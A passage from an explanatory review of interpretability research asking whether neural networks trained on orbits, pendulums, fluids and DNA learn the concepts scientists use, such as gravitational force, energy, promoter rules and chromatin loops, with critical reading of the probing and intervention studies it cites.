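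The model with the long history also predicted better. Fitting a curve to many points averages out the errors in each, while a calculation from two points is sensitive to an error in either. A developer selecting for accuracy would therefore have picked the Keplerian model and might never have found the Newtonian one.

Liu and colleagues stress that their changes were general: nearby places should look similar to the network, small errors should not grow, and the recent past should matter most. They contrast their approach with earlier systems that had much of the physics built in. But they limited the history to exactly two positions because Newton's law needs only two to determine the next. Someone who didn't already have the law would have had little reason to try this, especially since it made the predictions less accurate.

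Their orbits were also simpler than those of Vafa and colleagues. Each system had one planet and a star of fixed mass, and the data used a single time interval, so the pull on the planet depended only on its position. The network never had to infer a star's mass from its planets' motion.

### Decoding a force and learning one

The two studies tested different things, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues showed that a linear probe can read the force from their two-position model. They did not change the model's internal representation of the force to see whether the predicted position moved with it, so it is still unknown whether the model uses the force. The readout is not trivial, since the same probes did worse on the long-history model. But position and velocity determine the ellipse, and the ellipse determines the force, so both models could contain the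 information needed for either concept. The models differ in which concept a linear probe can read accurately.

Vafa and colleagues tested how the model uses its knowledge when it has to learn something new, rather than looking inside it. This is closer to what we usually want from a concept, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may have no representation of force, or it may have one that the further training did not use. Like a linear probe, their method can test only for a concept that the researcher specifies in advance.

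The natural next step would be to run the adaptation test on the repaired models. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian model would cope better with situations unlike its training data. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) provide some related evidence in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They kept the 7,000 bins and the next-token training but changed other parts of the design, then trained each version further on 25 force measurements per orbit. They scored the predicted directions by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle.

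The plain model averaged 0.337 over the planets of our solar system. The best version averaged 0.544, or an error of about 57 degrees. It described each planet's position relative to its star, and it had an extra training objective that linked the network's activations for the same planet from one moment to the next. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without further training, the scores fell to 0.271 and 0.413. The design clearly helped, but these force results come from a single training run, and even the best model was far from Newton's law. Again, the version that forecast orbits most accurately was not the one that learned the force best.

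### A network with a place for the force

A network can recover the law of gravity in full if its designers supply enough of the surrounding physics. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used 30 years of real positions for 31 bodies, made up of the sun, the planets and the larger moons. Their network calculates one quantity for each of the 465 pairs of bodies and applies it to both bodies in opposite directions, as Newton's third law requires of a force. It then adds up the quantities for each body and divides the total by a number it learns for that body, following Newton's second law (acceleration is force divided by mass). Training adjusts both the pairwise calculation and the learned numbers to match the observed accelerations.

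The design therefore includes a place for the force and a place for each mass, but it doesn't specify how the force depends on distance or what the masses are. The researchers applied symbolic regression to the part of the trained network that calculates the force. The search tested more than 100 million formulas, and Newton's law scored highest. The learned masses were off by about 9% on average. When the researchers replaced that part of the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the original network.

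Most of the masses the network got wrong were those of bodies with little influence on their neighbours, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. The data contained little information about these masses, just as the simulated orbits contained little about the masses of light planets. Lemos and colleagues say the recovery was possible only because of the assumptions they built in, including Newton's second and third laws and the assumption that space looks the same in every direction.

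### Which concept the data favour

Kepler's ellipse is also a correct expert concept, so the Keplerian model should not be read as a failure to find the "real" one. Wentworth defines a good abstraction as a summary that helps predict distant things, and for a lone planet the ellipse fits that definition better than the force does. The force changes from moment to moment, while the shape of the ellipse, like energy and other conserved quantities, stays the same throughout the orbit. Together with the planet's place on the curve, that shape determines where the planet will be years later. The law of gravity becomes the better summary only when a learner must also predict the motion of apples, comets and planets that pull on each other.

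These results count against the unique version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which allows only one natural set of concepts. Liu and colleagues trained both models on the same kind of orbits, and the amount of history available to each model determined which concept it represented best. We would expect this if concepts are merely convergent. The results also fit the useful version, since both models learned a concept that scientists recognise.

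A language model could similarly predict people's moral judgements either from the overall pattern of what a community approves of or from the considerations that lead people to approve, such as who gets hurt and who agreed to what. Both methods would work for familiar cases, and the first might be more accurate because it would also capture habits and prejudices that the considerations leave out. The two methods would give different predictions for new kinds of cases that the community had not yet judged.

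## Conserved quantities that models encode but do not use

The orbit studies left open whether a model uses a force that a probe can read from it. Researchers have tested this more directly for conserved quantities, which stay the same while a system moves. Energy is the best-known example. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, energy should be one of the easier concepts to recover, since it was one of the lasting quantities in Wentworth's example of balls bouncing in a sealed box.

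Consider a pendulum with a 1-kilogram weight on a light rod 1 metre long. If θ is its angle from straight down and ω is how fast that angle changes, in radians per second, its energy is

*E* = ½ω² − 9.81 cos θ

The first term is the energy of motion and the second depends on height. Suppose someone releases the weight from rest at 60°. At release, ω is 0 and cos θ is 0.5, so *E* = −4.905. Only differences in energy matter, so the minus sign has no significance. At the bottom of the swing, cos θ is 1 and ω is 3.132, so *E* = 4.905 − 9.81 = −4.905 again. A weight released from 90° has an energy of 0 throughout its swing.

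### Why a constant quantity need not be energy

Some methods are designed to find conserved quantities. *AI Poincaré* (Liu and Tegmark, 2020) starts from the fact that every conservation law restricts the states a system can reach. Two numbers, θ and ω, describe the pendulum, so its state is a point on a plane. Because the energy is fixed, the point moves around one closed curve. The number of conserved quantities is the dimension of the plane minus the dimension of the curve, 2 − 1 = 1.

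To measure the dimension from recorded data, the method takes a state from the trajectory, adds random noise, and has a neural network pull the result back towards the trajectory. After thousands of repeats, the returned points spread out along the directions the motion allows and hardly at all along the others. Counting the directions with almost no spread gives the number of conservation laws. The count was right for all five systems Liu and Tegmark tried, including a planet around a star and three bodies pulling on one another. A separate search then found formulas for 10 of the 13 laws.

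If a quantity *E* is conserved, so is *E*², 2*E* + 7 or any other function of *E*. As *Machine Learning Conservation Laws of Dynamical systems* (2024) points out, a system with one conserved quantity therefore has infinitely many. To find a formula, Liu and Tegmark required the quantity to equal 1 on one trajectory and 2 on another. A model that learns only from trajectories has no such constraint, so it could encode a conserved quantity that a linear probe for energy would miss.

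In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a network *f* to turn each state of a physical system into a single number. Training penalised the average of (*f*(next state) − *f*(current state))², to keep the number constant along a trajectory, and also penalised the network if the number hardly varied between trajectories. The squared correlation (*R*²) between this number and the true energy was 0.711 for a thrown object, but only 0.00056 for a pendulum and 0.0002 for a weight on a spring.

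This measure detects only straight-line relationships, so the number could score near zero and still depend on energy. For a pendulum that swings back and forth, every quantity that stays exactly constant is some function of its energy. The network may have found one that falls and then rises as energy increases, such as (*E* + 3)², which can have almost no correlation with *E*. Or it may have found a quantity that changes slowly, which would look nearly constant because the recorded states were only 0.005 seconds apart. Either way, training for constancy did not lead the network to the quantity physicists use.

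*R*² rose to at least 0.996 on all three systems when training also rewarded the network for matching each trajectory's true initial energy, up to scale and zero point. Bukowski and colleagues call this weak supervision, but it gives the network a label for every trajectory, so the result does not count as recovery.

### Accurate motion with drifting energy

A model can also predict motion well without keeping the energy constant. Bukowski and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into its output in stages, to predict how the state would change over 0.005 seconds. They repeated the prediction to build one-second trajectories. The table compares the standard deviation of the energy within a trajectory for the true motion and the model's.

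| System | Mean squared error of the trajectory | True variation in energy | Model's variation in energy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrown object | 0.0018 | 0.000015 | 0.11 | 7,500 |
| Pendulum | 0.00034 | 0.00000063 | 0.023 | 36,000 |
| Weight on a spring | 0.0064 | 0.0000011 | 0.025 | 23,000 |

The ratios make the variation in energy look larger than it is. The true energy is constant, so the figures in the third column are numerical error, and more precise arithmetic would raise the ratios without changing the model. The pendulums in the data had energies between about −9.8 and 4.5, so a variation of 0.023 is less than 0.2% of the range.

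On the other hand, this drift built up within a single second, roughly half a swing. The model was also helped to conserve energy: at every step it received the output of a network trained to track energy, and a correction then nudged the state back towards its starting energy. Bukowski and colleagues, who did the work for a course at Yale, ran each condition only once, so the exact figures could change with repeated runs.

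### Overwriting the energy inside a model

Drift in a model's output does not show what the model encodes. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) used a four-step procedure to test both whether energy can be decoded from a model and whether the model uses it.

1. Fit a linear probe for energy to the activations *h* at one layer. The probe's weights give a direction *u*, scaled to length 1.
2. Choose two states, a target and a donor. Replace the target's value along *u* with the donor's and leave the rest of its activations alone: *h′* = *h*(target) + (*u·h*(donor) − *u·h*(target)) *u*.
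3. Let the model carry on from *h′* and predict one step ahead.
4. Repeat this for many pairs, and correlate the change in the prediction with the difference in energy between donor and target.

For example, the target might be the pendulum released from 60° and the donor the one released from 90°, whose energy is 4.905 higher. A correlation near 1 means the output follows the donor's energy, and a correlation near 0 means the overwriting has no systematic effect. As a control, Liao and Cao made the same kind of edit along random directions.

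The first experiment used a small network that predicts a pendulum's next state from its current one. A probe recovered the pendulum's energy with an *R*² of 1.00, but overwriting the encoded energy had almost no effect on the prediction. The correlation was −0.01, and the effect was 0.3 times that of a random edit.

The same edit had a strong effect on a different target. Liao and Cao trained a small extra network, called a head, to take the same activations and output the largest angle the pendulum would reach. This angle depends only on energy, because ω is 0 at the turning point, so cos θ = −*E*/9.81. For example, energies of −4.905 and 0 give angles of 60° and 90°. The correlation for this target was +0.97.

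The difference makes sense because predicting the next state does not require knowing the energy. When the weight is at rest at 60°, its angular velocity 0.02 seconds later is about −9.81 × sin 60° × 0.02 = −0.17 radians per second. The calculation needs the angle and the current angular velocity, and working out the energy first would not help.

Liao and Cao found the same pattern in other systems.

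| System | Quantity | *R*² of the probe | Correlation, next state | Correlation, target that depends on the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Circuit with a coil and capacitor | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Body pulled towards a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Two-body orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Wave | Energy | 0.13 or 0.99, depending on training | 0.00 | +0.97 |
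| Poseidon-B (fluids) | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

The next-state figures are consistently close to zero, but those in the last column vary a lot. The two gravitational systems obey the same law, yet the last-column figure for angular momentum was +1.00 in one and +0.35 in the other.

Momentum is an exception to the pattern. It is a weighted sum of velocities, which the model outputs, so an edit along the momentum direction shifts the output whether or not the model uses momentum as a concept. Liao and Cao therefore treat such cases separately. Their figures here are also unreliable. They report an impossible correlation of −1.02 for two weights joined by a spring, and −0.69 elsewhere for what appears to be the same case.

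The largest model tested was Poseidon-B, a foundation model with 158 million parameters that other researchers had trained to simulate fluids. At its deepest layer, the flow's kinetic energy (its total energy of motion) was decodable but had almost no effect on the predicted flow. The result shows that the pattern is not limited to tiny networks. But Poseidon-B is a U-Net, a design that also passes information around the deepest layer, so the later layers could have obtained the energy by another route.

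For the wave, by contrast, the network trained to predict the next state had barely formed the concept of energy, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. A probe for energy reached an *R*² of only 0.13 in that network, compared with 0.99 in a network trained on a target that depends on energy. Liao and Cao's summary of their results lists the 0.99 next to the next-state correlation, which wrongly makes the wave look like another example of energy that a model encodes without using.

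### What the overwriting test can show

Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective determines whether a model uses a quantity. Most of their evidence comes from the heads, which they trained after the original model was finished. If a head has learned to calculate energy from certain activations, its output will change when someone changes the energy in those activations. The +0.97 for the pendulum therefore shows that the energy is available for later use, but not how the original network would have developed under a different objective. The wave comparison is better evidence because the networks themselves had different objectives.

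The test can also miss a quantity that the model uses but stores in several places. Liao and Cao acknowledge this. They measured the effect for the pendulum, using networks of different widths and an output that depends on energy.

| Neurons in the hidden layer | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R*² of the probe | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Correlation after overwriting | +0.36 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.37 | +0.19 |

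All of these outputs depend on energy, but in the widest network the test gives a correlation of only +0.19. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that a large model does not use a quantity. In the next-state network, Liao and Cao also overwrote 5 and then 16 directions at once, and the effect was still no larger than that of random edits. This makes hidden copies less likely in the pendulum model, but the comparison is less sensitive with several directions because random edits also begin to affect the output.

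Copies of this kind clearly exist in larger models. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn by predicting hidden parts of videos. They tried to change a ball's direction of motion as encoded in the model's activations. Editing one probe direction left an average error of more than 80°, while editing all of the several dozen probe directions they had found reduced it to less than half a degree. They measured the error with another reading of the activations, so the result shows that the model encodes the information redundantly, but not that it uses the information.

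Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, found another way a failed edit can mislead. They trained a model on a simulated world with two moving discs, shown to it only as a row of 128 pixels. A linear probe recovered the discs' positions and velocities with an *R*² of 0.872. They then tried to move a disc by editing the model's activations, and scored the predicted picture from −1 (matching the original scene) to +1 (matching the edited one).

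Edits along the probe's directions scored −0.10. Replacing the activations at one layer with the output of a second network, trained to produce activations from the positions and velocities, scored +0.59. The model could therefore respond to a moved disc, even though the probe's directions were not the right ones for moving it. Brodjian and colleagues think the second network succeeded by writing a rough version of the next picture into the model, so this result does not prove that the model stores positions either.

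The controls also make the high *R*² values less impressive. With a more flexible probe, an untrained network's *R*² was within 0.03 of the trained network's in nearly every version of this world. A pendulum model receives the angle and speed as input, and energy is a simple function of the two, so a probe might recover energy from almost any network with enough neurons.

Overwriting energy alone has a more basic problem. A pendulum's angle and speed determine its energy, so no state can combine the angle and speed of one swing with the energy of another. Such a state would have no physically correct next state, so there is no expected change to look for in the output. Predicting from the angle and speed alone is arguably a sensible response to the edit. Liao and Cao themselves call next-state prediction from a full state the "worst-case objective" for finding a conserved quantity that a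 model uses.

Brodjian and colleagues explain such results in terms of the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. For a pendulum, that summary is the angle and speed, and energy adds nothing to it. They tested the idea by changing what their disc model had to predict. In a version with only 8 pixels, the model had to fix its internal state before learning which viewpoint to draw the next picture from. The best score for edits along the linear probe's directions rose from +0.21 to +0.55. This supports Liao and Cao's main claim better than the extra heads do, because the model itself was trained to meet a different requirement.

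### Whether the test predicts failures

Liao and Cao argue that their measure can help predict which models will fail on unfamiliar inputs. They examined twelve models on a task with a shortcut, meaning a clue that works on the training data but not on such inputs. A probe recovered the relevant quantity with an *R*² of 1.00 in all twelve, so decodability could not be used to predict which models would fail. However, the gap between the two correlations (the one for the quantity-dependent target minus the one for the model's own output) had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

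But the models fell into two groups. Six relied on the shortcut and had a gap of about −0.13 and an accuracy of 0.14. The other six had a gap of about +0.66 and an accuracy of 1.00. Any two well-separated groups give a correlation close to 1. The measure evidently distinguishes these two kinds of model, but nobody has shown that it can rank models that rely on a shortcut only partly.

### Large models of fluids and video

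In large physics models, good prediction seems to make energy easier to decode. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, probed models trained only to predict the next state of simulated fluids. For two kinds of simulation that the best model predicted well, the probe's estimates of internal energy correlated with the true values at 0.83 and 0.91, compared with 0.32 and 0.25 for a probe on the raw inputs. For exploding stars, which every model predicted poorly, no correlation exceeded about 0.2. The researchers also decoded gravitational force from a frozen orbit model, with a correlation of 0.91, and found that further training of the kind Vafa and colleagues used destroyed this correlation. None of these tests shows that a model uses the quantity decoded from it.

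*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) also shows why baselines matter. Ghorbani set out to show that models which generate human movement encode physical information missing from their output. At each denoising step, such a model already has an estimate of the finished movement. When Ghorbani tuned a probe on that estimate as carefully as the probes on the internal layers, adding information from an internal layer improved predictions of balance and flight by at most 0.01. The one clear exception was how fast a jumping body falls, and even there the advantage faded as the noise disappeared.

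Some physical concepts do affect what a model produces. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) steered Walrus, a foundation model trained on many kinds of physical simulation. They used the average difference between its activations on flows with vortices and on smooth flows as the steering direction. Adding this direction to the activations made vortices appear in a smooth flow, and subtracting it removed them from a flow that had them. But a vortex is not a conserved quantity, and it is part of what the model has to predict. Fear and colleagues also ask whether the edit changes the simulated physics or only makes the picture look more like a vortex.

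Results for video generators are similarly mixed. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) decoded speed, gravity and total momentum (which is conserved when balls collide) from three video generators. They could make a ball roll right instead of left by editing activations, but found no edit that worked for the other quantities. They note that their probes read the state of a scene and do not test whether the model follows the law that connects one state to the next. Choosing which layers to edit is also hard. In the video models examined in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), physical plausibility is easiest to decode from the middle layers, but disturbing earlier layers affects the video most.

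A language model is more likely to use a moral concept it encodes than the pendulum network is to use energy. The pendulum's angle and speed are enough to predict its next position, so the network doesn't need its energy as well. In human writing, the next word often does depend on a moral judgement, as when a story describes what someone did and another character then calls it cruel. Predicting "cruel" at the right moments requires a concept of cruelty or something that can stand in for it. A model needs the concept less when it predicts what the characters do next, because their aims and habits may be enough.

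## DNA models: genes and motifs found, regulatory rules missed

A strand of DNA is a chain built from four kinds of nucleotides, abbreviated A, C, G and T. DNA usually has two strands running in opposite directions, with A paired with T and C with G, so either strand determines the other. DNA models learn to predict nucleotides from the surrounding sequence, much as protein models do with amino acids. One of the largest is Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute released in 2025. It predicts each nucleotide from up to a million earlier ones, and it was trained on DNA from all the main branches of life, including bacteria, plants and animals, and from viruses that infect bacteria.

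Some concepts biologists use for DNA describe local patterns. Coding regions, which specify proteins, are among the easiest to detect. Cells read them three nucleotides at a time, and 3 of the 64 possible triplets mean "stop". Random DNA would contain a stop about every 21 triplets, but a coding region can run for hundreds without one. In plants and animals, introns often interrupt the coding parts of a gene. Cells cut the introns out of the gene's RNA copy and join the remaining pieces, called exons. Motifs are short patterns where particular proteins attach, often to switch a gene on or off.

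Other concepts describe how these parts are arranged. A promoter is the stretch of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene, and in bacteria its motifs must be a certain distance apart. On a much larger scale, human DNA folds into loops that bring together places hundreds of thousands of nucleotides apart.

### Features inside Evo 2

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, trained sparse autoencoders on the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. Its *Interpreting Evo 2* describes how the researchers focused on layer 26 of 32 and used equal amounts of DNA from organisms with and without a cell nucleus. They found features that respond to coding regions, boundaries between exons and introns, and RNA molecules that help build proteins. Another feature responds to prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), an overview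 published a year after the model's release, also lists binding motifs among the concepts the model learned.

Goodfire scored the matches with the same lenient version of F1 that Simon and Zou used for proteins, so a high score does not show that Evo 2 represents where a region such as a prophage begins and ends.

The most surprising features respond to α-helices and β-sheets, two common shapes within folded proteins. DNA specifies a protein's amino acids, which determine its shape, so this concept is two steps removed from the training data. In one stretch of *E. coli* DNA, the features lined up with the protein structure that AlphaFold 3 predicted. This is one example, and Goodfire had picked layer 26 because its features looked the most interesting. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) used the same autoencoder, with 32,768 features, and treats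 a feature as only a candidate if it was selected and displayed on the same data. Goodfire reports only early signs of success in steering Evo 2, so there is little evidence that the model uses these features.

Probes can also read medically important information from Evo 2. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes a probe trained to separate harmful mutations from harmless ones. Given one of each, it ranks the harmful one higher 99.7% of the time. But the labels came from ClinVar, a public database of human mutations. Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues point out in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements* (2025) that ClinVar's criteria include computer predictions, which often depend on how little a position has changed across species. Evo 2 can also learn this from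 its training data, so the labels and the model may agree partly for the same reason that protein models agree with BLOSUM62.

Another apparent recovery involved labels more directly. Goodfire reported that Evo 2's activations reflect how closely bacteria are related, with a correlation of 0.98 between distances in one part of the activations and distances on the evolutionary tree. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), a replication done in under a week, found a correlation of 0.50, perhaps because it used different species. It also mentions that part of Evo 2's training data tagged each organism with its place in the biological classification, so Evo 2 had seen labels for this concept.

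Much smaller models also have motif features. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (Guan, He and Zhang, 2025) examined a 6.6-million-parameter version of HyenaDNA, a model trained only on human DNA, and compared 8,192 features with known motifs on chromosome 14. Some features had fairly high precision, so they usually responded in the right places, but recall varied and the features missed many instances of the motifs.

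Other features in HyenaDNA respond to a single nucleotide, such as C. Like the features for single amino acids in ESM-2, they are not evidence of learning. The motif features are better evidence, although Guan and colleagues don't report a comparison with a scrambled network. Even so, a motif is a pattern of letters, so a feature can match it without representing anything about the protein that binds there.

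### The prophage feature on other genomes

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested Evo 2's prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes in which experts had marked 386 prophages. In some genomes the feature responded cleanly to the prophages. In others it was noisy or responded mainly to different parts of the genome.

On the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, the feature scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. geNomad, a specialised tool that also searches for known viral genes, scored 0.794. The feature did well for something that emerged without prophage labels, but older methods could also detect most of what it detects. The true scores may be slightly higher, because the models also flagged 22 likely prophages that the experts' annotations had missed.

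Lindsey and colleagues suggest two reasons for the uneven results. Evo 2 may have had too little training data from some groups of bacteria, or it may spread the concept over several features, only one of which researchers have identified. The classifier's small advantage fits the second explanation, but the classifier was also imperfect, so that explanation cannot account for all the errors.

Training clearly helped. On separate 8,000-nucleotide pieces of DNA, a linear probe on Evo 2 distinguished viruses from bacteria with a score of 0.974, compared with 0.704 for an untrained network of the same design. The models also used more than nucleotide frequencies, because every model's score fell to 0.13 or less when the researchers shuffled the nucleotides in each piece, which keeps the frequencies but destroys the order.

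### Promoters with a part in the wrong place

*E. coli* copies a gene using an enzyme that attaches to two motifs in the promoter. The −35 box is ideally TTGACA and the −10 box is ideally TATAAT, and they should be 16 to 18 nucleotides apart. The UP element, a stretch rich in A and T before the −35 box, can compensate for a weak −10 box, and so can the triplet TGT directly before the −10 box. Both help only in those positions.

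*The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) uses these rules to test whether DNA models represent the arrangement of a promoter or only its contents. It mainly compares three kinds of artificial sequence, each 100 nucleotides long and mostly random filler.

| Version | −10 box | UP element | TGT before the −10 box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | Weak (TGTAAT) | None | No |
| Compensated | Weak (TGTAAT) | Before the −35 box, where it works | Yes |
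| Scrambled | Weak (TGTAAT) | Between the two boxes, where it does not | Yes |

A model that has learned the rules should give the compensated version a higher probability than the broken and scrambled versions. A model that only gives higher probability to sequences with more A and T should also rank the compensated version above the broken one, because the UP element adds A and T, but it should score the compensated and scrambled versions equally. Unlike renaming amino acids, this test makes a change that should matter and checks whether the model responds.

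| Model | Training DNA | Compensated scored above broken | Compensated scored above scrambled | Correlation of score with A and T content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | Human | 63% | 48% | 0.78 |
| Evo 2, 1 billion parameters | All domains of life | 60% | 46% | 0.96 |
| Nucleotide Transformer | Human | 54% | 40% | Not reported |
| GROVER | Human | 52% | 52% | Not reported |
| Caduceus | Human | 49% | 42% | 0.87 |
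| Hand-built model | None | 100% | 98% | Not reported |

No DNA model reliably scored the compensated version higher than the scrambled one. HyenaDNA did score it higher than the broken version more often than chance, but seemingly because of letter frequencies. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the compensated version's UP element with random letters that had the same share of A and T, HyenaDNA still scored it higher than the broken version 62% of the time, almost the same rate as before. With an element that had less A and T, the rate fell to 54%.

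The hand-built model has only about 100 parameters, but its success is little evidence of how hard the rules are to learn, because Cheng and Zhang wrote them into it. These rules include a bonus for a stretch rich in A and T at exactly the right position. A second version, with rules for relative order and spacing but no fixed positions, still scored 92% on the scrambled comparison. Both results show that a model with the rules can pass the test. When Cheng and Zhang removed the position rules, the hand-built model scored 63% and 56%, similar to HyenaDNA.

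Four of the five DNA models had little chance to learn these rules because they were trained on human DNA, and human cells do not use this kind of promoter. Cheng and Zhang describe GROVER as a bacterial model, but the title of the paper that introduced it refers to the human genome. Only Evo 2 was trained on bacterial DNA, so the evidence that models fail to learn bacterial promoters from bacterial DNA comes from one model.

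### How strong the preference for A and T is

Cheng and Zhang conclude that the models have learned to treat DNA rich in A and T as more like a promoter. But part of the correlation arises simply because sequences with an uneven mix of letters are easier to predict.

Their scores are natural logarithms of probability. If all four letters are equally common, the best a model can do with random filler is to give each letter a probability of 1/4, for an average score of ln(1/4) = −1.39 per letter. If A and T each make up 40% of the filler and C and G each make up 10%, the average improves to

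0.8 × ln 0.4 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 = −1.19

An intact promoter in the test has about 88 letters of filler. If the share of A and T in that filler rises from 50% to 80%, a model could improve its total score by about 17 just by adjusting to the new mix of letters. HyenaDNA's score rose by 22.7, so this adjustment could explain most of the rise. The same calculation gives an improvement of about 7 when the share falls from 50% to 30%, but HyenaDNA's score rose by only 1.4. This suggests that the model is also biased toward A and T.

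The result on wrong positions is less certain. Sequences with the UP element in a wrong place scored 0.55 higher than those with it in the right place under Evo 2 and 0.75 higher under Caduceus, but 0.46 lower under HyenaDNA. Cheng and Zhang say the first two results invert biological reality, but they tested only 30 sequences per position. HyenaDNA's scores for the same arrangement typically varied by about 4 from one random filler to another. If the other models' scores vary as much, differences this small could be noise.

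They also report that composition matters 46 times as much as position, but this figure compares changing about half the letters in the sequence with moving a nine-letter element. A fairer comparison is between removing the UP element and misplacing it. Removing it lowered HyenaDNA's score by 3.70, about 8 times the effect of misplacing it.

Their test of direction is flawed in a different way, because they expected the models to prefer a promoter to its reverse complement, the same DNA read from the other strand. Genes lie on both strands, so a genome contains promoters facing both ways, and a model is right to give the two versions equal probability.

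### Loops in human DNA

Human chromosomes fold into neighbourhoods, within which stretches of DNA touch each other more often than they touch DNA outside. Many of the boundaries contain binding sites for the protein CTCF, whose motif is 19 nucleotides long and has a direction. A ring-shaped group of proteins pulls the DNA into a growing loop and tends to stop where two CTCF sites face each other. Reversing one site can therefore disrupt the loop, even though the motif is still complete.

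*Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (Lee, 2026) tested whether the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 represents this organisation. Lee replaced 36 boundaries, each 5,000 nucleotides long, with random letters and measured how much the average probability Evo 2 assigned to the surrounding million nucleotides fell. Doing the same at comparable places away from any boundary lowered the probability slightly more, but the difference could easily be chance. Lee also deleted or reversed 24 CTCF motifs. This lowered the probability less than random edits of the same size elsewhere did, and that difference is unlikely to be chance.

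Lee then had Evo 2 write new DNA and used another model, Orca, to predict from the sequence how it would fold. To test boundaries, Lee gave Evo 2 the 32,000 nucleotides before a real boundary and had it write the next 5,000. The typical strength of the new boundaries was 0.407, compared with 0.587 for the real ones. To test loops, Lee supplied 5,000 nucleotides containing one CTCF site and had Evo 2 write the facing site and everything in between, typically 175,000 nucleotides. Half of the ten attempts contained a suitable pair of sites, but the typical strength of the predicted loop was only 0.054, compared with 0.388 for real loops.

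Lee concludes that Evo 2 has learned the local grammar of CTCF sites but not the organisation between distant ones. The evidence that it learned the local grammar is weaker than it seems. Four of the ten new boundaries contained a CTCF motif, but with the cut-off Lee uses to find motifs in real DNA, about 1 in 10,000 positions match by chance. If the same cut-off applied to the new sequences, a random stretch of 5,000 nucleotides would have about one match across its two strands. Orca predicted strong local boundaries around many of the new CTCF sites, which is better evidence that Evo 2 puts them in suitable surroundings.

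### Probability and function

Both studies rely heavily on the probability of a whole sequence, which is a poor guide to whether the DNA works. Many repetitive stretches are easy to predict even when they have no function, so scrambling them can lower the probability more than scrambling a CTCF site. This may explain why Lee's random edits had such large effects.

Tomaz da Silva and colleagues used a more sensitive method that records how changing one DNA letter alters the model's predictions elsewhere in the sequence, much as the categorical Jacobian does for proteins. In yeast, this method found the binding sites of regulatory proteins about as well as motif descriptions based on binding experiments, and much better than the model's probabilities did.

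The method also revealed links between separate elements. In a fruit fly promoter, changing the TATA box motif altered the predictions for a second motif at the point where copying begins. In yeast introns, the start of the intron was linked more strongly to its true end than to similar letters elsewhere in the intron. These models had learned from sequence alone, mostly the 2,000 nucleotides before each coding region. They evidently represent which elements belong together, but these results don't show whether they represent the correct distance between them. To test that, researchers could move the TATA box and check whether the link weakens. The same method could test Evo 2 on Cheng and Zhang's promoters with less interference from the random filler.

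Working DNA also provides some evidence. Arc Institute reports that 16 of 285 viruses designed with Evo 2 infected bacteria. Such a virus relies on the bacterium to copy its genes, so a successful design needs working promoters. But Arc had fine-tuned the model on thousands of similar viruses, and the model may have reproduced their arrangement without learning a general rule.

### Possible reasons for the failures

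Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, argue that training on sequence prediction does little to teach a model regulatory rules. Evolution leaves clear patterns in protein sequences, but many different DNA sequences can produce the same regulatory activity, and the nucleotides that matter are scattered among many more that don't. A model can therefore predict most of the genome well while missing the regulatory rules.

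The DNA sequence may still contain the information, since Orca predicts folding from sequence, although it needed measurements of real folding for its training. Lee argues that a model without information about cell types cannot in principle learn how DNA folds, because folding differs between cell types. That explains why a model might miss loops found only in some cells, but not why it would miss the general rule that CTCF sites should face each other. If a model trained only on whole genomes learned that rule, the argument that sequence alone provides too little signal would be much weaker.

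Lee also suggests that bacterial DNA, which has no CTCF, dilutes what Evo 2 learns about human DNA. Relevant training data does seem to matter, since in the prophage test a model with 110 million parameters trained on bacteria and their viruses scored 0.658, close to the 0.680 of the far larger Evo 2. But Evo 2 scored highest of the DNA models despite its mixed data. Training the same network only on animals with CTCF would settle the question for loops, because if it still failed to pair the sites, dilution would not be the main problem.

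The network's design could also be responsible. Evo 2 reads from left to right, so it cannot use a later CTCF site when it predicts an earlier one. Lee recommends models such as Caduceus, which reads in both directions and treats the two strands alike. Caduceus also failed the promoter test, but this is weak evidence against the design explanation because Caduceus was trained on human DNA. To test the explanation, researchers would need to train both designs on the same genomes. If both models failed equally, reading direction would be an unlikely cause.

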